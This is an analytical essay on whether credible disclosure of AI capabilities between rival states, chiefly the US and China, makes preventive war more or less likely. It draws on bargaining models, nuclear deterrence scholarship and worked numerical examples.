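Stokes has also said that American agencies should work out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. If they did, a credible Chinese announcement of a breakthrough could supply that intelligence. Yet the report also argues that AGI does not automatically bring dominance, which weakens the case for striking. If China could reach AGI first without being able to impose its will on the United States, waiting would harm the United States much less than Powell's condition requires.

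### What an attacker has to believe

A preventive attack makes sense only if AI can bring a decisive advantage, the state that is behind believes such an advantage is coming, and an attack would delay it. (A large power shift short of total dominance might do for Powell's model, but hardly for an attack on a nuclear power.)

Experts disagree widely about whether AI can bring a decisive advantage. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence could find even the quietest nuclear submarines, and that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces before it could use them. A reader who had investigated the question replied to Delaney that the chance of a decisive advantage was below 10 percent, because almost none of the proposed weapons would reliably disable a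 nuclear arsenal. Both judgments concern machines that nobody has built, and neither side has much evidence.

Timing makes the premise harder to satisfy. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would have to improve military power very suddenly to be decisive, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But a sudden leap can provoke a preventive attack only if a rival foresees it while its own forces can still deter or defeat the leader. Disclosure may be most dangerous during this period, since the leader's internal results might be the only convincing sign of the coming leap.

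A rival's incentive to attack also depends on what its leaders believe AI will do. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines which conditions would create pressure for preventive war. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI, the paper finds that the odds are highest if leaders expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. The newsletter adds that experts who convince a government that AI will transform the world may also convince it that it cannot let a rival develop the technology first.

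Governments may never become so alarmed. Another of Delaney's readers expects even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that spread slowly and out of sight, much as computers did. In that case a visible lead in public models might provoke nobody. The same lead could look very different if the leader also revealed that it had used its unreleased models to track submarines. (A rival that is unsure whether a shift is coming faces a harder choice than the one in Powell's model.)

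### Whether an attack would only postpone the shift

Even a government that believes all this might gain little by attacking. In Powell's model, the winner eliminates the loser and keeps the stake forever. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that theories of this kind do not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless one state destroys the other. Bombing data centers would not destroy the rival state, which would still have its researchers, its algorithms and probably copies of its models. It could rebuild in places harder to find or hit, and it would have a new reason to hurry. The attacker might face the same power shift a few years later, with a more hostile rival.

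A strike that only delays the shift in power can still be worthwhile if the attacker loses little by it. Suppose the declining state now receives half of what the territory yields, or 0.5 per period, and will receive nothing once power shifts next period. A strike that postpones the shift by four periods preserves that income for four periods, which is worth about 1.5 today after discounting. The strike is worthwhile if the attacker loses less than that, even though the shift eventually comes. An all-out war in which it lost 3.5 would not be worth fighting for the same delay. The attacker therefore has to be confident that the other side will limit its response, which the attacker cannot guarantee.

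In an AI race, a delay could also change who finishes first. China's best public models are only months behind America's. If the gap between the two countries' secret projects is similar, an attack that stopped American training for a year could put China ahead, as long as China's work continued. The United States has far more computing power and might recover sooner than China expected. It would also have an obvious reason to attack Chinese data centers in return, since it would now be falling behind.

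## The view that some secrecy keeps the peace

On this view, full openness about AI is the wrong aim, and a state might do best to leave its rival in some doubt. A rival may start a war because it underestimates a state's hidden strength, but it may also attack preventively if the state proves it is ahead. A rival that suspects hidden strength has a reason to hold back, and one that cannot tell whether it is falling behind has less reason to attack quickly.

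Much of the research on military secrecy, however, explains only why a state benefits from keeping secrets. Such secrecy often does not make war less likely.

### Deterrence by doubt

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) makes the best case that secrecy can keep the peace. It models a big power with advanced weapons and a small power that may be developing them. Inspectors could easily establish the truth, without error, but the small power can refuse to admit them.

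The big power may be a dove, which does not want to attack, a hawk, which attacks whether or not the small power is armed, or an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances are 40 percent for a dove, 10 percent for a hawk and 50 percent for an opportunist. The small power loses 10 if it is attacked while unarmed and 6 if it is attacked while armed. It also loses 0.5 if it runs a weapons program, which succeeds half the time.

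With inspections, opportunists and hawks both attack an unarmed state, so its expected loss is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Only hawks attack an armed state, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. A successful program therefore reduces the expected loss by 5.4. A program that succeeds half the time is worth 2.7, so the small power always tries to arm. But half of these programs fail, and inspectors then reveal to the big power that the small power is unarmed. The overall risk of attack is 35 percent.

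Without inspections, the big power cannot see whether the small power has weapons, so having them no longer affects the big power's decision. They are useful only for self-defense, where they save the small power 4. If the risk of attack is 25 percent, the program is worth 0.5 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.5, which equals its cost, so the small power may build only some of the time. That can be enough to deter opportunists who have little to gain from attacking. If most opportunists are like this, the risk of attack can settle at 25 percent, with less arming and less war than under inspections.

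Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt," and mention Israel's ambiguity about its nuclear weapons as a possible way to deter enemies without inviting sanctions or an arms race. In their model, even an armed state has a reason to refuse inspectors, so a refusal doesn't necessarily expose a state as weak. There is a small chance that an armed state's leader would share the weapons with terrorists, and revealing them might convince the big power that it faces such a leader.

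A country that lags in AI might try something similar by leaving a rival unsure whether it has planted malware in the rival's power grid. But the argument works only if the cost of arming is moderate. If arming is very expensive, the small power stays unarmed even under inspections and the big power gains nothing from ambiguity, while if it is very cheap, the small power probably arms anyway. The United States and China seem closer to the cheap case, because both have strong commercial reasons to build advanced AI whatever the other discloses. The argument better fits a smaller country deciding whether to start a military AI program.

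In a version where the big power can speak first, some opportunists demand inspections because they would act on the findings. Doves and hawks both sound conciliatory, because neither needs the information and both want the small power to stay unarmed. A demand for inspections therefore encourages the small power to arm. A government that receives a proposal for AI transparency might reasonably wonder what its rival would do if it learned that the government was weak.

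### Fear of strength and contempt for weakness

Doubt about a state's military strength may also help it if its enemies would react in opposite ways to the truth. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with two potential attackers, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other if it is becoming strong. In the model, the country can sensibly keep both uncertain, depending on how hawkish the potential attackers are and how good their intelligence is.

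A single rival could pose both dangers. China might press harder over Taiwan if it learned that American military AI was weak, or consider a preventive attack if it learned that this AI was about to become overwhelming.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro reach nearly the opposite conclusion about preventive war. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarizes their argument that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investment, not economic growth. If a rival could see a state's investment perfectly, it would attack before the investment made the state stronger. Knowing this, the state would not invest, and there would be peace. Preventive war over military investment therefore requires uncertainty about whether the state is investing.

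A defender of secrecy can answer that much investment in AI is already visible, and that fear of attack has not stopped it. Transparency cannot keep the peace by deterring companies from building data centers that they will build anyway. The objection to secrecy is stronger for a secret military program, such as one to track a rival's submarines, because a government might never start it if it expected the rival to find out.

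### Hiding strength to win the war

Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, analyzes what happens when a strong state pretends to be weak to catch its rival unprepared, as China did in Korea. In late November 1950 the American command estimated the Chinese force at no more than about 70,000 "volunteers," less than a quarter of its real size. The UN had more than 440,000 troops. Chinese soldiers hid by day, and units that had to march in daylight had orders to stand still if an aircraft appeared.

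Slantchev believes that China would have preferred to deter the American advance, and a visible army might have done so. But American aircraft could have attacked a visible army before it fought, and the United States could have prepared a stronger offensive. China therefore had to choose between improving its chances of avoiding war and improving its chances in the war.

Suppose A would beat an unprepared B with probability 0.9 if A is strong and 0.3 if A is weak. Against a prepared B, those probabilities fall to 0.7 and 0.25. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, and preparing reduces B's by another 0.1, so B prepares only if it thinks the chance that A is strong is greater than one in three. A can then demand at most 0.55 without leading B to prepare.

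A strong A would get 0.65 from fighting a prepared B, so it would rather fight than accept a settlement that gives it 0.55. But it would get 0.85 from fighting an unprepared B. It will therefore make the modest demand only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that B rejects it and goes to war unprepared. In this case, A gains from secrecy by drawing B into a war.

A feint can also end peacefully. If war costs each side 0.15, the modest demand rises to 0.65, while fighting a prepared B is worth only 0.55 to a strong A. A strong A may then prefer to pose as weak and settle for the modest demand rather than ask for more and risk war with a prepared B.

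Slantchev still thinks the practice makes crises harder to resolve. Once A has encouraged B to feel confident, A cannot treat B's confidence as evidence that B is strong, so A ignores signals that might otherwise have made it cautious. Feints become less common as surprise becomes more damaging, because B then prepares even when it has less reason for suspicion. If governments expect very damaging surprises from AI, they may prepare for the worst against both strong and weak rivals.

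### Creating uncertainty on purpose

Most of these models assume that one state starts with private information, but Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, model two states that start with none. The states invest in military capacity and then bargain, and if bargaining fails they fight with what they have built. Across a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact capacity, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori think this explains why states spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about the balance of power.

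The earlier example, in which A demands 0.8 from a weak B and 0.5 from a strong one, shows how this can happen. Suppose B can now become strong at a cost of 0.2. If A is sure that B has not armed, it demands 0.8. B then does better by arming in secret and fighting, which is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, than by accepting 0.2. But if A is sure that B has armed, it demands only 0.5, and B could have saved the cost of arming. B therefore does better by making whichever choice A does not expect.

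In equilibrium, B arms 60 percent of the time and A makes the larger demand two-thirds of the time. War breaks out when A makes the larger demand of a B that has armed, which happens 40 percent of the time. If A could see whether B had armed, B would always arm, A would always demand 0.5, and they would never fight.

Secrecy reduces arming here, as it does for Baliga and Sjöström, but it also raises the risk of war from zero to 40 percent. The results differ partly because Baliga and Sjöström leave out bargaining. Their opportunist attacks a state it discovers is weak, whereas here A can get what it wants from a weak B by asking. The argument that secrecy keeps the peace is therefore most convincing where exposing a state's weakness would lead to an attack and not just to a worse deal.

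### When a secret is worth revealing

Governments have to decide whether to keep particular secrets, as well as how secretive to be in general. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) studies "clandestine capabilities," which may stop working once a rival knows about them. Unlike a tank, a cyberattack that depends on a software flaw may fail once the enemy learns of the flaw and fixes it.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) bases the choice between hiding and revealing a capability on how easily the rival could counter it and whether the state has other ways to do the same job. A state should hide a capability that is easy to counter and hard to replace, and can reveal one that is hard to counter and easy to replace. The other combinations are less clear. The paper's example of a secret worth keeping is CANOPY WING, an alleged American program to disrupt Soviet military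 command, which the Soviets could probably have countered fairly easily. After the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, however, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defense communications. It had other sources of intelligence, and the Soviet air-defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

Whether a state does better to hide or reveal a capability can change over time. Long explains in the 2021 International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* that the United States hid its ability to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. It spoke much more openly about this ability in the 1980s because it had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines, and it hoped to convince them that the competition was not worth continuing.

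Green and Long do not discuss advanced AI models, but their test can be applied to three things a leading state might have.

The case for concealment is clearest when a state holds a stock of vulnerabilities in a rival's software. A rival that learns of a flaw may be able to fix it within days, and if that flaw was the only way into an important network, the state loses access it cannot replace. A state whose AI system finds new flaws every week could reveal a few to prove what it can do without losing much. But this would encourage the rival to search its own software, perhaps with similar AI, and it might find the rest.

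A large computing cluster passes the test for disclosure much more easily. It does not depend on a flaw that the rival can fix, and matching it takes chips, electricity and time. Much of it is visible anyway. However, the test does not account for the possibility that the rival will attack the cluster. A government could reduce that danger by disclosing its total computing power without identifying the buildings where its best models are trained.

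The hardest case is a model that plans military operations better than a rival's staff can. The rival can't remove that general advantage just by learning about it, which favors disclosure. But a rival that learns such a model is possible may hurry to build or steal one, and it might not need long, since the best public models are only months apart. Specific plans are easier to counter once revealed, because an enemy can prepare for them. A government might therefore reveal the model's results in exercises but hide the model and its plans.

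Green and Long recommend considering this kind of partial disclosure, in which a state shows what a capability can do but not how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to counter stealth aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, also favors partial disclosure, and adds that forces may use a weapon badly if total secrecy keeps them from practicing with it under realistic conditions.

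The test shows when disclosure benefits the state that discloses. A state might pass up a chance to reassure its rival because the secret would be more useful in a war. Green and Long do recognize that secrecy can harm peace, since a hidden capability cannot deter anyone.

### Provocation and leaks

Ambiguity can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, as it did in 2003 after Iraq left doubts about weapons it no longer had. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an opportunist may also attack an armed state that it would have left alone had it known the state was armed. They respond that openness exposes unarmed states that doubt would have protected. Which effect is larger depends on how many opportunists are eager to attack and how many are only mildly tempted, which the model does not determine in general. With AI, a rival might also have to guess how soon a capability will be ready, and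 fear that it will be ready soon could make an early attack look attractive.

Secrets can also come out at a bad moment. The Soviets learned about American submarine tracking from a spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy. They responded by building longer-range missiles and keeping their submarines closer to home, and the United States needed years to recover some of its lost advantage. A leak from an AI laboratory during a crisis could be more dangerous. A rival that thought it was nearly equal might suddenly learn that it was far behind and that the leader had misled it, with no time to adjust or check whether the leak was accurate.

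Defenders of secrecy can reply that partial disclosure leaves less for a leak to reveal. A state could also keep a secret in normal times and disclose it when war looks likely. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) finds that soldiers and leaders have often revealed their capabilities credibly without losing much by it, which suggests that this is feasible. But Long doubts that it would usually achieve much. A rival might back down, fix the weaknesses it had just learned about, and reopen the dispute two years later. AI can change a lot in two years, and the state that disclosed its secret might have a better one by then, but so might its rival.

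## The view that attacking a nuclear-armed rival would not pay

James Fearon's 1995 article supplies much of the theory behind the fear that AI could lead to war, but Fearon doubts its most alarming application. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even superintelligence would probably not let a state conquer a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons. If he is right, the United States and China would have little to gain by attacking each other, even if one of them underestimated the other's AI or correctly saw itself falling behind.

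The nuclear revolution began when states became able to destroy each other's cities without first defeating each other's armies. Before then, a small state facing a determined great power needed a powerful ally. North Korea has a tiny economy and only about 7 percent of America's population or 2 percent of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion by either. The United States has thousands more warheads but cannot make North Korea stop developing its own. Fearon expects a country that grows rich through AI to face the same limits. Russia is a similar example, discussed in an interview by Luisa Rodriguez. Its economy is about one-fifteenth the size of America's, but when it cares enough about an issue, it can always threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war.

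### Plans that nobody can test

A state could escape this situation only by destroying its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them, or by building a defense that stopped nearly all of them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time. AI might become very good at finding them, but the attack would also depend on sensors, missiles and people carrying out thousands of steps correctly, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. Air traffic control is also complex, but its operators can test and correct it every day, whereas a government planning a disarming strike would have only simulations based on its own assumptions about the enemy. Fearon adds that the government would struggle to tell whether AI had made those simulations more accurate or more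 misleading.

As an invented example, suppose an attacker must destroy 100 launchers and has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one survives. If the simulations were slightly too optimistic and the true chance of destroying each launcher is 95 percent, the chance that at least one survives is above 99 percent.

The rival could also make the attack harder by adding decoys or hiding weapons on the seabed. A colleague of Fearon's suggests that the nuclear powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of antisubmarine forces. A cyberattack on the rival's command system would disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government. States can guard against cyberattacks by disconnecting nuclear systems from outside networks more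 rigorously than they do now. Fearon also cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors to track all these weapons may be beyond any computer.

Fearon considers a perfect missile defense even less likely. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys can overwhelm a defense. Even if a defense stopped every missile, a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, as traffickers already smuggle drugs. Russia seems to have responded to American missile defense by developing weapons that avoid it, including Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo.

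The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of war. Capable enemies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would often lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 succeeded partly because the French and British commanders were slow to see where the main attack was coming from. If they had seen it sooner, they might have cut off and encircled the German army. AGI could perhaps identify the best plan available, but that plan would still be a gamble. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike with that risk of failure.

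Both arguments assume limits to what AI can do. Fearon concedes that he has no answer if AI could brainwash a country's leaders or the officers who control its nuclear weapons. He calls debates that allow AI any power consistent with physics "Calvinball," after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. It is fair to ask those who predict such powers for evidence, but Fearon cannot rule them out.

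A partial advantage is easier to imagine. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that autonomous weapons might disable an enemy's command systems very quickly, and that AI might locate its nuclear weapons. A state that feared this would have to take warnings seriously even when they were ambiguous. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified. Fearon largely agrees. He considers a planned disarming strike unlikely and worries more about preemptive attack in a crisis where each side fears that the other is about to strike.

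### An auction in risk

Nuclear weapons also change what decides a dispute. Fearon compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. A state losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as the conventional balance of power.

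Suppose state A would accept up to a 5 percent risk of nuclear war to win a dispute, and state B would accept up to 8 percent. If both knew this, A would give way at once. If neither knew the other's limit, they might both keep raising the risk, and A would give way only after they had run a 5 percent chance of nuclear war.

The two states would therefore still be uncertain about each other, but more about resolve than strength. If A proved that it had better AI models, B would learn little about how much risk A would accept. This weakens both the argument that disclosing which state leads in AI would prevent a war of miscalculation between nuclear states and the argument that it would provoke one.

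Fearon does not think nuclear weapons make war impossible. States can still fight over territory that neither considers vital, and AI might help the side that first uses it well. China, for example, could use AI to improve its targeting and disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. Hidden conventional strength could matter a great deal in such a war, even if neither China nor the United States could safely invade the other.

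But Fearon guesses that AI will favor defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons can detect and hit them. He also argues that the threat of cyberattack could make leaders more cautious. A commander who suspects that an enemy has broken into the army's networks will have less confidence in any complicated operation. If both sides feel this way, he thinks the effect could be "a mild force for peace."

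Rendall and colleagues expect nearly the opposite effect from secret cyberattacks, which they fear could lead a state into a war it wrongly thinks it can win. Which effect is larger depends on what the victim suspects, because a government has a reason to hold back only if it knows its networks may be compromised. Fearon also concedes that a state would gain a large conventional advantage, at least for a time, if it alone could find and remove intrusions while disabling its enemy's systems.

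### How little nuclear risk it takes

The earlier example of a known power shift shows how nuclear weapons could remove the temptation to attack by raising the cost of war. The declining state had an even chance of winning a territory worth 10, and war cost it 3.5, so attacking was worth 0.5 × 10 − 3.5 = 1.5. The rising state could offer it at most 1 to stay at peace. If war costs 4 instead, attacking is worth 1, the same as the offer. At any higher cost, the declining state does better to accept the offer, even though it will get nothing later.

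Even a small risk of nuclear war can add the missing 0.5. Suppose the declining state would lose 100 in a nuclear strike, ten times the value of the whole territory. If the war has a 1-in-200 chance of leading to such a strike, its expected cost rises by 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5, from 3.5 to 4.

The declining state's own nuclear weapons matter too, because they limit what it can lose by waiting. In the original example, the rising state could later take everything. Suppose instead that the declining state's nuclear weapons let it keep a tenth of the territory from next period on. This is worth 1 next period, or 0.9 today, so peace is worth up to 1.9. The declining state would then prefer peace even if war cost only 3.5. Fearon's essay gives a reason to expect something similar in practice, since a nuclear state can resist coercion over its vital interests even when its rival has much better AI.

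*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more general rule for nuclear first strikes. Suppose an attacker loses I by launching a strike, which succeeds with probability π, and failure brings a disaster with a further loss of D. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If the chance of success is 90 percent, D is 900 and I is zero, the prize would have to be worth more than (0.1 × 900)/0.9 = 100.

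The same paper argues that this restraint disappears in a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser completely and the loser could not retaliate. In its model, waiting does not make a global catastrophe less likely, so a racer would not delay deploying AGI even if the catastrophe would be very damaging. The argument depends on the premise that a lead in AGI would overcome a secure second strike, which Fearon rejects.

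### Burdette and Demelash on preventive war

The RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash reach a similar conclusion about war without relying on Fearon's claim about what AI can do. They suppose that AGI will radically change the balance of power, as its advocates predict, and ask what states would then do.

According to passages quoted by Import AI, Burdette and Demelash think that whether a state would attack preventively depends on four variables: how leaders expect power to shift, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes both war and extreme demands that the rival might make once it is stronger. Powell's model assumes that a rising state will take whatever it can, but Burdette and Demelash leave open whether leaders expect this. A government that expects to live tolerably with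 a stronger rival has less reason to attack it.

Burdette and Demelash analyze three scenarios in which a state might start a preventive war. They find that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

This finding is somewhat surprising, since most arguments about AI and preventive war concern a state that attacks because it is falling behind. But there are plausible reasons for it. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and might use it to attack more effectively, whereas a state that wants to stop a rival from developing AGI has to act on a forecast, with the weapons it already has.

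If the leader is the more likely attacker, a lagging state may take a bigger risk by proving that it has nearly caught up than the leader takes by proving that it is ahead. Suppose the United States had AGI and learned that China was three months from building it. American leaders who wanted to keep their monopoly would have three months to act. But China could start rebuilding after any attack that left its researchers and algorithms intact, so the United States might have to attack repeatedly, risking nuclear war each time.

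The working paper compares the two motives for preventive war. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still calls war unlikely but compares the motives for preventive attacks, a broader category. A state might be very unlikely to start a war but fairly likely to sabotage a data center.

In the later version, Burdette and Demelash also describe the beliefs that might persuade leaders to attack. Leaders would have to expect a decisive and permanent loss of power that left them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them. They would also have to think they could prevent this by force without starting a general war. Nuclear weapons make it hard to believe that a large attack would stay limited, but they discourage a small one much less.

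### Mistaken beliefs about AI

Fearon's case rests on what AI can actually do. In another essay in the collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe it can do. Leaders might attack because they wrongly think that a rival will soon be able to destroy their nuclear weapons. This could happen even if experts knew the danger was imaginary, because leaders might not listen to them.

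Fearon has a good reply to one version of this objection, in which a leader wrongly believes a disarming strike would succeed. He thinks such a belief would seldom lead to a planned attack, because the plan would have thousands of untested steps and the leader would need a very strong reason to risk the country's cities on it.

Fearon's reply is less complete when a leader fears the rival's first strike. He recommends making the state's own nuclear forces harder to destroy, and is confident that this is possible. But it takes time, and a government might become alarmed before it could build new submarines. Fearon also admits that some countermeasures are themselves dangerous. For instance, nuclear devices hidden in an enemy's cities could cause a crisis if the enemy found one.

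A government that fears a rival's future AI would still have to consider that the rival could answer an attack with the nuclear weapons it already has. Mueller replies that desperate states have started disastrous wars before, as Japan did in 1941, and that Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. The comparison deserves to be taken seriously, although Japan's enemies did not yet have nuclear weapons.

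In the known-shift example, a 1-in-200 chance of a nuclear strike costing 100 was enough to deter an attack when the territory was worth 10. If leaders think ten times as much is at stake, and the other costs of war also rise tenfold, the chance has to be 1 in 20 to deter them. A government that expects to lose its independence will therefore accept much more nuclear risk than one that expects to lose an island.

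Mueller does not predict that leaders will become this desperate. China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy the technology, hoping to use it better. A strike on American laboratories would interfere with that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. Mueller adds that deterrence has often worked, and he sees no clear reason why it should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

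Weisiger also thinks the pursuit of military AI will be destabilizing only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. Companies seeking investment have an incentive to make such claims, and Mueller advises a leading state not to add to them. If he and Weisiger are right, credible disclosure could prevent an attack by showing that a system was less powerful than its developer had claimed.

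### Attacks below the nuclear threshold

Fearon's argument is most convincing for invasions and large strikes. Mueller points out that attacks below some level must carry little risk of nuclear retaliation, even if neither side knows exactly where that level is. A state could hack a training run, sabotage a power supply, or kill a few important researchers. The victim might not be able to prove who was responsible, and an attacker that expects to remain hidden is hard to deter with threats of retaliation.

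The threat to respond in kind might also fail to deter an attack. A state that was losing the AI race could welcome an exchange of attacks that damaged both sides' AI projects, if the leading state had more to lose.

Such an attack can be worth trying even if it probably won't work, as long as the expected losses are small. In the earlier example, a strike that postponed the power shift by four periods was worth about 1.5 to the declining state. If that state would lose 100 in a nuclear war, it should not carry out a strike with more than about a 1.5 percent chance of leading to one, even if the strike were certain to succeed. Suppose a cyberattack has only a 10 percent chance of achieving the same delay, but just a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to nuclear war. Its expected gain is about 0.15 and its expected loss from nuclear war is 0.1, so the declining state benefits on average from trying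 if its other expected losses are below 0.05.

Governments might not need to believe in superintelligence to prepare attacks on a rival's data centers. According to a defense of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction published by AI Frontiers, intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology. They can develop these attacks without a national decision that AI threatens the country's survival, though using them would be a more serious step.

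Fearon's essay offers only a partial answer. If reaching AGI first gives no decisive advantage over a nuclear state, a rival has little reason to take costly or dangerous measures to prevent it. But a modest commercial or military advantage might justify sabotage that seemed cheap and safe. His advice to disconnect nuclear command systems from outside networks is also harder for AI companies to apply to their own systems, because customers use their models over the internet.

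Mueller's own qualification supports this view more. Attacks small enough to hide may also be too small to achieve much, and the American AI industry has many companies and data centers. An attack might delay one laboratory by a few weeks while other laboratories continued their work. Stopping AI development across the whole country would take a much larger attack, which would be harder to hide.

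Small attacks can also lead to larger ones. *Revisiting the stability instability paradox in AI enabled warfare* cites the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's view that nuclear weapons deter nuclear war but may permit a "spate of smaller wars." Neither Waltz nor the deterrence theorist Robert Jervis was confident that states could keep such wars small. AI could make this harder if AI laboratories and armed forces shared data centers. An attacker might intend only to delay a new model, but if military systems also failed, the victim could mistake the attack for the start of a disarming strike.

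## When disclosure lowers the risk of war and when it raises it

A government considering a preventive attack has to forecast how fast its rival will grow stronger. In the example of a known power shift, both states knew that the declining state's chance of winning was about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. In an AI race, the declining state may know only that the leader has a new model, and not whether that model will transform the leader's armed forces or improve them slightly. Its decision then depends on how likely it thinks a transformation is, so a disclosure that changes this estimate can either prevent an attack or cause one.

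### A rival unsure of the leader's pace

Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, so attacking today is worth 1.5 to the declining state, and a benefit next period is worth 0.9 times the same benefit today. But the leader's progress may now be fast or slow, and only the leader knows which.

If progress is fast, the rival's chance of winning falls to 0.1 next period and peace is worth at most 1, as before. If progress is slow, the chance falls only to 0.45, as in the gradual shift, and peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

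Let f be the probability the rival assigns to fast progress. Peace is worth up to 1.9 − 0.9f to the rival. It attacks if this is less than 1.5, which happens when f is above 4/9, or about 44 percent.

Suppose the probability of fast progress, f, is 0.3 and the rival estimates it correctly. If the leader keeps its progress secret, peace is worth up to 1.63 and the rival never attacks. If the leader always discloses its progress credibly, the rival attacks whenever it learns that progress is fast, which happens 30 percent of the time.

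If the probability of fast progress, f, is 0.6, peace is worth only 1.36 to the rival, and under secrecy it is certain to attack. It attacks even in the 40 percent of cases where progress is slow and it has little to fear. Disclosure prevents those needless wars and cuts the risk of war to 60 percent.

| Probability of fast progress | Risk of attack under secrecy | Risk of attack under full disclosure |
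|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 60% |

Disclosing AI capabilities raises the risk of war when uncertainty about them deters a rival from attacking, and lowers it when the uncertainty itself alarms the rival. The choice to disclose matters most near the threshold between these cases, where a leader can most easily misjudge which one applies.

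The rival gains from disclosure in both cases because it can choose better once it knows the truth. If the leader concedes as much as it can, disclosure raises the rival's average payoff from 1.63 to 1.78 when f is 0.3, even though war becomes more likely. A government may therefore sincerely want the transparency it asks for and still be more likely to go to war once it has it.

The threshold also depends on the cost of war. Suppose a small risk of nuclear war raises that cost from 3.5 to 3.75. Attacking is then worth 1.25, and the rival attacks only if f is above about 0.63. A rival that puts f at 0.6 now stays at peace under secrecy, while disclosure still carries a 60 percent risk of attack. If war costs 4 or more, attacking is never better than peace, so disclosure cannot provoke an attack. Openness is therefore safe if Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons holds, but secrecy could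 be safer if only a weaker version of it does.

### What the example assumes

In the example, the leader can hand over everything the territory yields today. If it could concede only half, peace would be worth at most 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 to the rival even with slow progress, and the rival would attack regardless of what it learned. A government that could not make large concessions over Taiwan, for instance, might gain little by proving that its AI was advancing slowly.

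The leader's offers also must not reveal whether it expects a breakthrough. A leader that expects one has more to lose from an attack than one that doesn't, so it might offer unusually generous terms to buy time. A suspicious rival could take those terms as a warning. The example rules this out by assuming that both kinds of leader make the same offer.

Finally, the result is based on the assumptions that the leader makes the same progress whether or not it has to disclose that progress, and that the rival believes what it is shown. Changing the first assumption can reverse the result.

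It is hard to say what value of f real governments would start with. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it, and that this complacency may reduce the risk of preventive war. Such a government would put f well below the threshold, where a convincing demonstration can only make an attack more likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* supports part of this reasoning. It models states that must estimate future power shifts from past and present capabilities, and finds that models with perfectly foreseen shifts predict too much war. But a government that already fears a breakthrough may attack because nobody can prove to it that none is coming.

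### Why silence may not stay ambiguous

When f is 0.3, secrecy prevents war only if leaders with slow progress also keep quiet, but they could concede less by proving that their progress is slow. Under secrecy, a leader has to concede at least 0.87 today to prevent an attack, because 0.87 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.5. A leader that could prove its progress was slow would have to concede only 0.6, which is 0.27 less.

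Once the rival expects slow leaders to disclose, it will conclude that a silent leader is fast, and attack it. The risk of war is again 30 percent, even though no fast leader has disclosed anything.

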